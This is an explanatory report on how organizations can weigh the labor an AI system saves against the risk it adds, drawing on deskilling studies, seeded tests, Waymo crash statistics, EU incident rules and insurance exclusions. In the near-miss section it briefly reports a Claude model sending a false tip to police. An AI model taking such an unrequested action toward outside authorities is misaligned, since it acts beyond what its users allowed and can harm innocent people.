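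People's results with AI are also a poor guide to what they can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could buy hints. Predictions based on the middle period were too high for people who had used hints and too low for those who had not. All the groups still improved with practice, so the hints probably slowed learning without destroying any skill.

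### Pilots, security analysts and soldiers

Aviation has used automation for much longer. Margondai and colleagues summarize a 2014 study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, which found that manual flying skills held up fairly well, but pilots' ability to keep track of the aircraft's situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next declined more. Automation also let pilots' minds wander. If the same is true elsewhere, security analysts are especially vulnerable to losing skills, because almost all of their job is diagnosing problems and deciding what to do next.

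Evidence about analysts is thinner. Bono's phishing trial measured automation bias within a single batch of emails. It did not test analysts after months of use or take the AI away from people who had grown used to it, so it does not estimate how AI use affects their skill. The programming experiment is the closest substitute, since debugging resembles an investigation, but it studied people learning a new tool rather than losing an old skill.

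None of the experiments above tested military operators, and the published usage figures for GenAI.mil do not show how well staff work without the platform. AI researchers have also paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject. Their search did not cover medical or human-factors journals, where much of this work appears.

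Security teams would also have more trouble noticing a decline in skill. The Polish researchers could look for one because colonoscopy has a standard detection rate that clinics can calculate for every doctor. Few security teams know their analysts' miss rate, so it could rise by several points without anyone noticing.

### What lost skill costs

A buyer can estimate the cost with a simple product:

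expected yearly cost = N × p × d × S

N is the number of cases a year, and p is the share of them in which the AI is unavailable or wrong. The drop in skill, d, is how much more often people now fail in those cases than they would have with their old skill. S is the cost of each failure.

As an illustration, suppose a power-grid operator deals with 200 serious faults a year, and its AI system is unavailable or wrong in 2 percent of them. Controllers in full practice would mishandle 10 percent of those faults, but after years of relying on AI they mishandle 30 percent. If each mishandled fault costs $500,000, the loss of skill adds an expected cost of 200 × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.10) × $500,000, or $400,000 a year.

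The formula goes wrong if AI failures and emergencies happen together. A storm that damages power lines may also cut off the data the AI needs. If the system fails in 10 percent of serious faults instead of 2 percent, the cost is $2 million, even if its failure rate for the whole year is tiny. A buyer should therefore estimate p from serious faults, not from the supplier's uptime figure.

An outage and a wrong answer also call for different estimates of d. In an outage, people know they are working without the system. When the system is running but wrong, they first have to notice the error, and relying on the system makes them less likely to. It is better to calculate the two costs separately and add them. The drop d grows as staff turn over. In the 20-person team, it is zero on the day of purchase and 15 points five years later, so a one-year pilot would estimate this cost at close to zero.

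### Skills that nobody needs any more

People have given up many skills without regret. Hardly anyone can weave patterned cloth by hand now, and keeping millions of people in practice would be a waste. Evidence about earlier tools is also encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills.

The formula is consistent with this objection, since the cost is zero when p is zero. A skill is obsolete if no one still needs it to review the machine's work or to take over from it. Manual arithmetic easily meets this test, because calculators are almost never wrong and a broken one can be replaced in a minute. The skill of handling security alerts does not meet it as long as analysts review some of the AI system's decisions to close alerts or have to work during an outage.

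The test is more useful when applied to parts of a job instead of the whole. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI tools spread. They kept debugging and code reading, which people need to catch the AI's mistakes. A firm could reasonably let code-writing skills decline and protect the other two.

A skill can also be worth learning because other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can do fractions, a student who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, an analyst who has never sorted routine alerts may not know what normal traffic looks like, which they would need to know to handle an unusual case.

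Better AI strengthens the objection because it lowers p. The harm from lost skill doesn't fall in proportion, though, because the cases a very good system gets wrong are likely to be the hardest ones, where skill matters most. A company could also make human fallback unnecessary by buying a second system, provided the two don't fail together. Otherwise it may need to keep only a few people in full practice. For example, if five controllers can run a grid by hand, the company doesn't need to drill two hundred.

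### Designs that limit the loss

The best-tested way to protect learning is an assistant that gives hints instead of answers. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 improved scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that offered hints improved practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam. Both versions used the same model, so the protection came from the instructions it was given.

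Hints have drawbacks at work, where a person may need the answer right away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the assistant unrestricted and tried to change how people used it. In their experiment, 704 people practiced fractions and then took a test without AI. Some saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help but only 1 if they had asked for the whole solution.

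The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for complete answers and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, which would lift a success rate of 60 percent to 69 percent. The points made no detectable difference. A feedback message costs almost nothing, so it is worth trying, but the result comes from a single online session, and staff who see the same message every day may stop reading it.

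When people ask for help may matter more than how often. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no difference. This is another reason to have analysts decide the most important cases before they see the AI's verdict. Help can also be too limited. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan cites, novices who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who received specific advice.

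Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve the skills of experienced staff unless someone also measures their results and tells them how they did. If the Polish study is right, doctors' detection rate fell after the AI system arrived, even though they still did 47 percent of their examinations without it.

Drills that focus on diagnosis, the skill that faded in pilots, are probably a better use of the time. Giving 40 controllers 50 hours of drills a year at $60 an hour would cost the grid operator $120,000. Halving the drop in skill would save $200,000 a year, or $1 million if storms knock out the AI as well. The 2,000 hours of drills should be subtracted from the hours the company says the system has saved.

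## How to measure the risk an AI system introduces

Tests of unaided skill assess the harm that follows when an AI system is unavailable, and a buyer can use five methods to assess harm while it is running.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | People's results before the system arrives | Their miss rate, false alarms and time to detection | The buyer measures too late or too little |
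| Seeded test | Planted problems | A miss rate | Planted cases differ from real ones |
| Incident rate | Harmful events and the amount of activity | Events per mile, alert or patient | Serious events are too rare, or conditions differ |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Accounts from staff, users and suppliers | Causes and early warnings | People do not notice errors or do not report them |
| Loss model | Miss rates, loss data and expert estimates | Expected loss and expected shortfall | Guesses look like measurements |

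### Measuring people first

Risk introduced is a difference, so half of the measurement concerns people. Before the security team turns on its alert system, it needs to know its analysts' miss rate, how often they escalate harmless alerts, and how long intruders stay in the network before someone finds them. (The team's figures are illustrative here too.)

A year after the AI is introduced, it is too late to measure how well analysts did the job without it. The AI closes 90 percent of the alerts, so nobody does the old job any more. Some analysts have left or are out of practice, which would make the AI look better by comparison.

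Old records can't fill the gap, because they list only the intrusions that somebody found, and one year has too few intrusions anyway.

The team can also run the AI for a few weeks on the alerts that analysts are handling, without letting its decisions take effect, and investigate every disagreement. This is cheap and safe. But even ten weeks would include only about 19 real intrusions, and the trial wouldn't catch those that both the AI and the analysts missed. The trial also wouldn't reveal automation bias, since the analysts never see the AI's verdicts.

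### Seeded tests

A seeded test plants known problems in live or realistic work and counts how many people or machines catch. The tester knows how many there were, so nothing can go missing from the total. The number of cases needed to tell two miss rates apart, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each process. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For miss rates of 10 and 14 percent, this comes to 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016, or about 1,030 intrusions on each side. The team receives 100 a year, so it would wait ten years for enough real ones.

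It could plant 1,030 cases in ten weeks. At 10 minutes each, the analysts would need about 172 hours to read them. Their time would cost $10,300, and writing the attacks would add to that. A bigger difference takes fewer cases to detect: about 200 to tell 20 percent from 10 percent, compared with about 3,800 to tell 12 percent from 10 percent.

Testing both processes on the same attacks can reduce the number of cases needed, because only the cases on which they disagree help measure the difference between them. If 8 percent of attacks get past both the analysts and the AI-assisted process, so that the two disagree on another 8 percent, about 390 shared cases are enough.

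Planted cases can mislead if they are the wrong kind. Suppose three-quarters of real intrusions use familiar methods and a quarter use new ones. Analysts miss 8 percent of the familiar kind and 16 percent of the new kind, or 10 percent overall. The AI-assisted process misses 4 percent and 44 percent, or 14 percent overall. A tester who plants only familiar attacks will find that the AI halves the miss rate, when it raises the overall rate by two-fifths. This error is likely because testers tend to copy attacks they know about. Reporting results separately for each kind of attack limits the damage, but testers still can't plant methods that nobody has thought of.

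The frequency of planted intrusions can also bias the test. An analyst on this team normally encounters a real intrusion about once every two months. During the ten-week test, that analyst would encounter six planted ones a week and would probably be more alert than usual, so the measured miss rate would be too low. Spreading the cases over a year reduces this effect but delays the result.

Analysts and language models may also learn to recognize a planted case from an odd user name or timestamp. A supplier that obtains the cases can tune its product to them. The team should therefore have someone outside the group write new cases and keep them from the supplier. That person also needs a way to withdraw a planted attack before an analyst disconnects a server because of it.

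### Incident rates and the rule of three

An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced them. A count without exposure is hard to interpret, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will usually have more crashes even if it drives better.

For serious events the count is often zero, which does not mean the risk is zero. If each trial has a chance p of an event, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest p that is still plausible:

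p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the security team rereads 1,000 closed alerts and finds no intrusion, the true rate of intrusions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. Across 180,000 closures that would be 540 intrusions, over five times as many as the network receives in a year, so the team has learned almost nothing.

The same rule explains a well-known result about driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that such cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. According to one of the study's figures, cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives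 the same distance.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. Its writer and colleagues instead ask how much the miles add to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose the engineers are 90 percent sure that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, their confidence rises to about 99 percent. If they had started at 50 percent, it would reach only 89 percent. This method is more realistic, but the result depends on the starting figure, which often comes from people who want to sell the car.

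### Driverless cars

Robotaxis have a more developed risk measure than any other AI deployment. Odometers record how far they drive, and police records of human drivers' crashes, which predate robotaxis, provide a baseline. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

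| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. To calculate the human rates, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which are 32 percent of the total by a federal estimate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

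In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. They read the crash reports that companies had submitted to the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not been a conspicuous self-driving car with expensive sensors. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

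The researchers' judgments about which crashes were reportable are subjective, but a rough check supports them. Police had been involved in 68 percent of the crashes classed as reportable and 16 percent of those classed as not reportable. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 3 percent higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes.

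An AI system's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimate is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use and adjusts for unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS covers the wider urban area without that adjustment. The two estimates also cover different periods. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 47 percent lower than even the IIHS figure, so Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either baseline, but the size of the difference depends on which one is used.

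#### Deaths

None of this establishes how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Its cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. By the rule of three, their true fatal-crash rate could still have been 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate of 2.2 for human drivers in those areas.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo was involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, compared that with the American average of one death per 80 million miles and concluded that Waymo's record was worse. Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion, since they are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

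The comparison also counts crashes in two different ways. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles. The national average uses the first method, and Waymo's rate uses the second because it includes only Waymo's own miles. Measured the same way, Waymo's rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles is below the 2.2 for human drivers in the IIHS data. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon whom Zipper interviewed, thinks that will take about 2 billion miles.

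#### Other criticisms

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive mostly on slower streets, which makes the comparison with human drivers unfair. Leaving out freeways answers part of this objection. But 48 percent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, so the streets were still not well matched. Waymo's weighting by neighborhood probably matches them better.

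Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which exaggerates the fall in injuries because there is nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had no occupants. The exaggeration is probably small, since a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and they deployed 95 percent less often per mile than those in human-driven cars.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that safety claims about driverless cars mean little without information about the remote staff who help them. The crash rate measures the cars and those staff together. If Waymo gave each remote worker twice as many cars to look after, its past crash rate would no longer be a reliable guide to safety.

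Software updates raise a similar problem. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update, while Waymo pools the miles from its versions because splitting them makes every estimate less certain. A compromise is to restart the count only for events common enough to measure. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new version needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is at least as safe as people. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. The same test for deaths would take well over 100 million miles. The buyer of an alert system should likewise repeat the seeded test when the supplier changes the model.

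Zipper's broadest objection is that comfortable, private robotaxis will increase driving even though they cost more than ordinary ride-hailing, so deaths per person may not fall even if deaths per mile do. With an injury rate 82 percent lower than human drivers', robotaxis raise the total number of injury crashes only if fewer than 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace miles that people would have driven. The IIHS figure of 81 percent puts the threshold at 19. A service that mostly took passengers from trains and drove empty half the time could fall below that threshold.

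People also disagree about which drivers to compare with. In New York, Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than the city's existing for-hire drivers, but Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says this is wrong. For-hire drivers are a sensible baseline if robotaxis mostly replace them, but serious crashes are so rare that a small fleet's rate will be unstable. Teoh and colleagues add that the average driver is a modest standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. A car can beat that average and still make errors that a sober, attentive person would avoid.

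Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Its competitors must report crashes, but outsiders can't calculate their crash rates without knowing their mileage.

### Incident and near-miss reports

Reports can explain individual failures, which rates cannot. They are most useful when they include near misses, errors that did no harm because of luck or another safeguard. For example, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but it landed in a spam folder. If the security team misses 14 intrusions a year and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have a catastrophe to learn from about once in seven years. But it could collect several near misses a year, such as cases where another control stopped an intruder after an alert was wrongly closed.

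An organization can trace an error only if it has labeled the AI's output. A useful label includes the system and version, the time, the input, the records the system consulted and the person who accepted the result. The Veterans Affairs hospitals had no such labels on notes written with help from a chat tool.

A team can also estimate how many errors nobody has found by comparing two separate sources of reports. Suppose the team's own searches turn up six intrusions that the AI missed, and outsiders, such as the police or a customer, report four. If two appear on both lists, the searches found half of the outsiders' cases, so they probably found about half of all cases. That gives an estimated total of 6 × 4 / 2 = 12, of which the team knows eight, leaving about four unfound. The estimate will be too low if some intrusions are easier for everybody to notice, which is usually true.

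### The EU's rules on serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act (text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to AI CERTs, a training company, providers must report within 2 days of becoming aware of a critical infrastructure incident or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) names two aims, an early warning system for authorities and clear accountability for providers.

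Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 27 an amending regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, the new dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery

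The postponement covers the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets their requirements. Article 73 is in a different part, so its start date may technically have passed. But its reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems and will cover few systems until the classification takes effect, so routine reporting will probably not begin before December 2027. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Commission's AI Office will receive the serious incident reports for the systems it supervises, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

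Labeling has moved faster. Since August 2026 the Act has required generative systems to mark their output as artificial in machine-readable form, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. A hospital could use these marks to find AI-written text, but it would still need its own labels because the marks don't have to identify the system's version or the person who checked the text.

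The reporting rules also leave out much security-critical work. The Act does not cover AI used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, and under its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The security team's alert system would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category. Near misses do not meet the definition of a serious incident. A buyer who wants reports on near misses or on incidents in systems like this one should write that into the contract.

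### Modeled losses

A buyer has to model losses that are too rare to count. The buyer starts with the miss rates from seeded tests, lists scenarios for what a miss could lead to, and assigns each a probability and a cost. Simulating thousands of years with and without the AI then gives the change in average loss and in expected shortfall. Experts supply any missing numbers, preferably as ranges. The buyer can first test the experts on questions with known answers. If an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the correct answer only half the time, the expert is overconfident and the model should use wider ranges.

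Risk estimates often look more exact than they are. The security team's four extra misses a year, at $1,087,500 each, cost $4.35 million. But a seeded test with 1,030 cases on each side has a margin of about 2.8 percentage points, so there could be between 1.2 and 6.8 extra misses a year. The chance that a miss becomes catastrophic could be one in 100, or closer to the one in 1,100 in NetDiligence's insurance claims. Combining the extremes gives an annual cost between about $0.2 million and $7.4 million. Reporting this range is more honest, and it shows that better data on catastrophes would narrow the estimate more than another thousand planted attacks would.

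### What insurers' prices and exclusions reveal

An insurance quote is another loss estimate, made by a company that loses money if the estimate is too low. A buyer could ask for a price with and without the AI system and treat the difference as a rough measure of the risk the system introduces. The difference also includes the insurer's costs and profit, and it covers losses only up to the policy limit. With a $10 million limit, a catastrophic miss costs the insurer $10 million instead of $100 million, and the average insured loss per miss falls to $187,500, or 17 percent of the full cost. Even a perfectly priced policy would therefore leave out most of the loss from catastrophic misses.

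In 2026 many insurers began to exclude AI losses from some policies instead of pricing them. In January, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained model able to create "content or responses", which would include most chatbots. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use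 the forms.

Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) adds that another insurer, Berkley, has introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute". The law firm also notes that cyber or property policies may still pay for business interruptions involving AI. The new general liability forms therefore matter more to a clinic whose chatbot gives harmful advice than to the security team, whose losses fall mostly under cyber cover.

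An exclusion is only weak evidence that the risk is high, because insurers also exclude risks that they cannot yet estimate or that could hit many customers at once. Many earlier policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so it was unclear who would pay. A lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says that the standard forms will help insurers define and price the risk. The law firm Fenwick says some insurers already sell separate AI cover. If more do, buyers will have prices to compare. An exclusion has no price, but buyers can tell from it that they will bear the loss themselves.

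### Where risk measures go wrong

Risk measures can be as misleading as hours saved, because many harms go unreported. People fail to report about 60 percent of property-damage crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate that Waymo cites. A false sentence in a medical record is much easier to miss than a damaged car, so counts of those errors may also be too low.

Better reporting can make a safer system look worse. Suppose the security team misses 14 intrusions in its first year with the AI and eventually finds 5 of them. The next year it misses 10 but searches harder and finds 7 of them. Its incident count rises 40 percent while its misses fall 29 percent. To judge whether the AI has improved, a manager should look at the seeded miss rate and treat the rise in reports as a sign that the searches are working.

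Changes in reporting rules can also change crash counts. Until June 2025, US companies had to report any contact with a driverless car. The threshold is now closer to the one for ordinary drivers, so reports will drop even if the cars drive the same way. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal records described 977 separate incidents, of which only 159 were crashes that a person might have reported to the police. The raw total would have overstated such crashes more than tenfold. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data, since researchers can't keep reading every account by hand as fleets grow.

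Gaming is harder to detect. The companies that file the federal crash reports redacted part of nearly every account, and sometimes all of it. A manager whose bonus depends on a low incident count can lower the count by discouraging reports, and a team that knows when a seeded test is running can check more carefully that week. Paying people for reports filed rather than incidents avoided removes the incentive to discourage reports, though it may bring in trivial ones.

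Counting only the harm that a new system does ignores the harm that continues without it. At the crash rates Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have had about 330 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over 271 million miles. Waiting for a perfect car would have meant accepting those extra crashes. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying a slightly safer car early prevents more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

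Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the opposing argument that a drug company may not skip a trial on the grounds that its patients would have died of cancer anyway. People in the path of a test car did not consent to it, and an average can hide new dangers for particular groups. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

The drug comparison supports testing before release and stopping when results are bad, but not demanding proof that would take decades. If an AI-assisted process missed 5 intrusions a year instead of 10, a security team that waited for ten years of real evidence would miss 50 extra intrusions. Seeded tests would detect a difference that large with about 430 planted attacks for each process. The team could then give the AI-assisted process a small share of its alerts and expand that share only while the miss rate did not rise.

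## Putting labor and risk into one purchasing decision

A buyer can weigh hours saved against risk introduced by putting both in dollars:

net value = labor saved − system cost − review and rework − added expected loss − cost of keeping skills

Added expected loss is negative when the AI prevents more harm than it causes. The buyer also sets a cap on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years, and rejects any system that exceeds it, however high its net value.

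Many buyers lack even basic figures for benefits and costs. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a British finding that only 8 percent of government AI projects showed measurable benefits and 16 percent showed forecast costs.

### Three versions of the alert system

Suppose the security team can choose among three versions of its alert system, each costing $100,000 a year. The original version closes 90 percent of alerts. A cautious version closes 70 percent and leaves the rest to analysts. An accurate version also closes 90 percent but rarely closes a real intrusion. These figures are illustrative and leave out review and skill costs for now.

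| | Original | Cautious | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts the AI closes | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Miss rate (analysts alone: 10%) | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Labor saved | $1.8 million | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Added expected loss | $4.35 million | $1.09 million | −$4.35 million |
| Net value | −$2.65 million | $0.21 million | $6.05 million |
| Expected shortfall (analysts alone: $145 million) | $189 million | $155 million | $116 million |

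The original and accurate versions save the same number of hours, and the cautious one saves the fewest. The accurate version has by far the highest net value, and the original is the only one that loses money. Labor savings make up less than a third of the accurate version's value. Most of it comes from catching the four intrusions a year that analysts alone would have missed.

The cautious version sends analysts 40,000 more alerts than the original. Reading the extra alerts costs $400,000, but the team misses three fewer intrusions, which saves about $3.3 million. Preventing one missed intrusion saves as much as it costs to read nearly 109,000 alerts.

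A system that closes 90 percent of alerts saves $1.7 million after its own cost, enough to cover 1.56 extra misses a year. It therefore breaks even at a miss rate of about 11.6 percent. The cautious version saves less labor, so it breaks even at 11.2 percent.

That margin is too small to rely on. Rechecking 5 percent of the cautious version's closures would cost $70,000 a year. If tests with planted attacks cost another $50,000 and a few days of work without the AI cost $15,000, the gain falls to about $78,000. The team couldn't confirm that gain, because distinguishing an 11 percent miss rate from 10 percent takes about 14,700 planted attacks for each process. Distinguishing 6 percent from 10 percent takes about 720.

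All of these values depend on the assumption that a catastrophe costs $100 million.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Break-even miss rate (90% closed) | Original | Cautious | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 19.1% | $0.95 million | $1.11 million | $2.45 million |
| $30 million | 14.4% | $0.15 million | $0.91 million | $3.25 million |
| $100 million | 11.6% | −$2.65 million | $0.21 million | $6.05 million |
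| $300 million | 10.6% | −$10.65 million | −$1.79 million | $14.05 million |

The loss figures are subjective, as critics of such calculations object, but the choice of version hardly depends on them here. The accurate version wins in every row because it saves as many hours as the original and misses fewer intrusions. The original beats the cautious version only if a catastrophe costs less than about $4.6 million. The loss figure matters more if the accurate version isn't for sale, since the team then has to decide whether to buy anything at all.

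The bigger danger is that a manager who wants the system will choose a low figure for the risk. Someone with no stake in the purchase should therefore set the range before any supplier bids. The labor figure is subjective too, since valuing saved time at $60 an hour means assuming that the team will use it well.

### Why a cap differs from a price

The net-value formula subtracts each dollar of added expected loss from the value, so a large enough saving can offset any amount of risk. If analysts cost $180 an hour instead of $60, the original version would gain $950,000 a year. But it would miss the same intrusions, and its worst years would still cost an average of $189 million.

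With a cap, savings can't make up for losses beyond a fixed point. If the company decides it could survive an average loss of at most $160 million in its worst years, it rejects the original version no matter how much analysts are paid. The cautious and accurate versions both pass.

The rule is separate because an average treats a $190 million loss as exactly 190 times as bad as a $1 million loss. The larger loss is worse than that for a company it would bankrupt, because the company would have no later years in which to make the money back. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed limit tends to work better than a price when the cost of control is uncertain and harm rises steeply past some point, as it does in the extreme case of bankruptcy.

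The cap should apply to total risk, including the risk the company already runs. If a company set the cap at $130 million, the risk from its analysts' work would already exceed it without AI. Only the accurate version would bring the total back under the cap, so a cap can be a reason to buy.

Owners shouldn't choose the cap alone when other people would bear part of the loss. A company worth $20 million can't lose more than $20 million of its own money, so a $20 million cap on its own losses would never rule out a purchase. Customers, lenders or regulators need a cap that counts everyone's losses.

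Whether a version passes the cap also depends on assumptions about rare events. If only one miss in 1,100 became catastrophic, the rate in NetDiligence's insurance claims, the original version would have an expected shortfall of about $102 million and would pass. The company should test the cap against a range of rates, as it does with the net value.

### What to measure, and who should measure it

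The team needs regular figures for every term in the formula and for the cap.

| Measure | What it captures | Who collects it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved, minus time spent checking and redoing | Labor, review and rework | The department using the system, by timing a sample of work | Quarterly |
| Miss rate on planted attacks | Undetected errors | A tester independent of the team and the supplier | Quarterly, and after every model change |
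| False alarms | Wasted analyst time and needless shutdowns | IT staff, from logs | Monthly |
| Time to find and undo a wrong decision | How far a loss can grow | The incident team | After every incident and drill |
| Incidents and near misses | Causes that the tests left out | All staff, through one reporting channel | Continuously, with a monthly review |
| Results without the AI | Loss of skill | The training manager | Twice a year |
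| Expected shortfall | Tail risk | The finance or risk office | Yearly, and before the AI gets new permissions |

The people who report hours saved shouldn't also run the tests, as Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests. *Contract management for AI technology*, part of a buying guide from the public procurement nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership, also divides the work among teams and suggests checking larger and riskier contracts more often. Its questions for each team cover milestones, payment, testing during development and user satisfaction, but not how often the system is wrong once it is in use.

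Sometimes speed affects the loss term as well. The OECD reports that Peru's Amauta Pro system cut the time courts need to draft protection measures for victims of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds. Delay is dangerous for the victim, so faster drafting probably reduces harm as well as saving work. A buyer would still need to know how often the drafts contain errors and whether judges catch them.

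Seven measures are justified for a $100,000 system if there is at least a 2 percent chance that the product is as bad as the original version, because a $50,000 test that keeps the team from buying that version avoids a loss of $2.65 million a year. For a team a hundredth of the size, seven measures are excessive, because it saves only about $18,000 of labor a year and can't spend $50,000 on tests.

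Small buyers can share the cost of testing AI systems. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, Chile's national digital agency built a "sandbox" where it checks suppliers' claims before the government deploys a system widely. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) reports that U.S. federal agencies have committed $5.6 billion to AI projects. One percent of that would be $56 million for testing. A central test can't fully replace a local one because it doesn't include a team's own logs and analysts.

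### What to put in the contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, put a standard AI clause for federal buyers, GSAR 552.239-7001, into effect on October 19, 2026. The clause covers language models that process government data and overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA adopted it as a departure from its regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. A private buyer has less bargaining power than the government but can copy much of the clause.

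#### Tests before scaling

The alert system might start with 10 percent of alerts, then move to 40 and 90 percent only if its miss rate on planted attacks stays below 11 percent. Under the GSA clause, the government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends trying such tests during the pilot, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model reveals little about the service the buyer will get.

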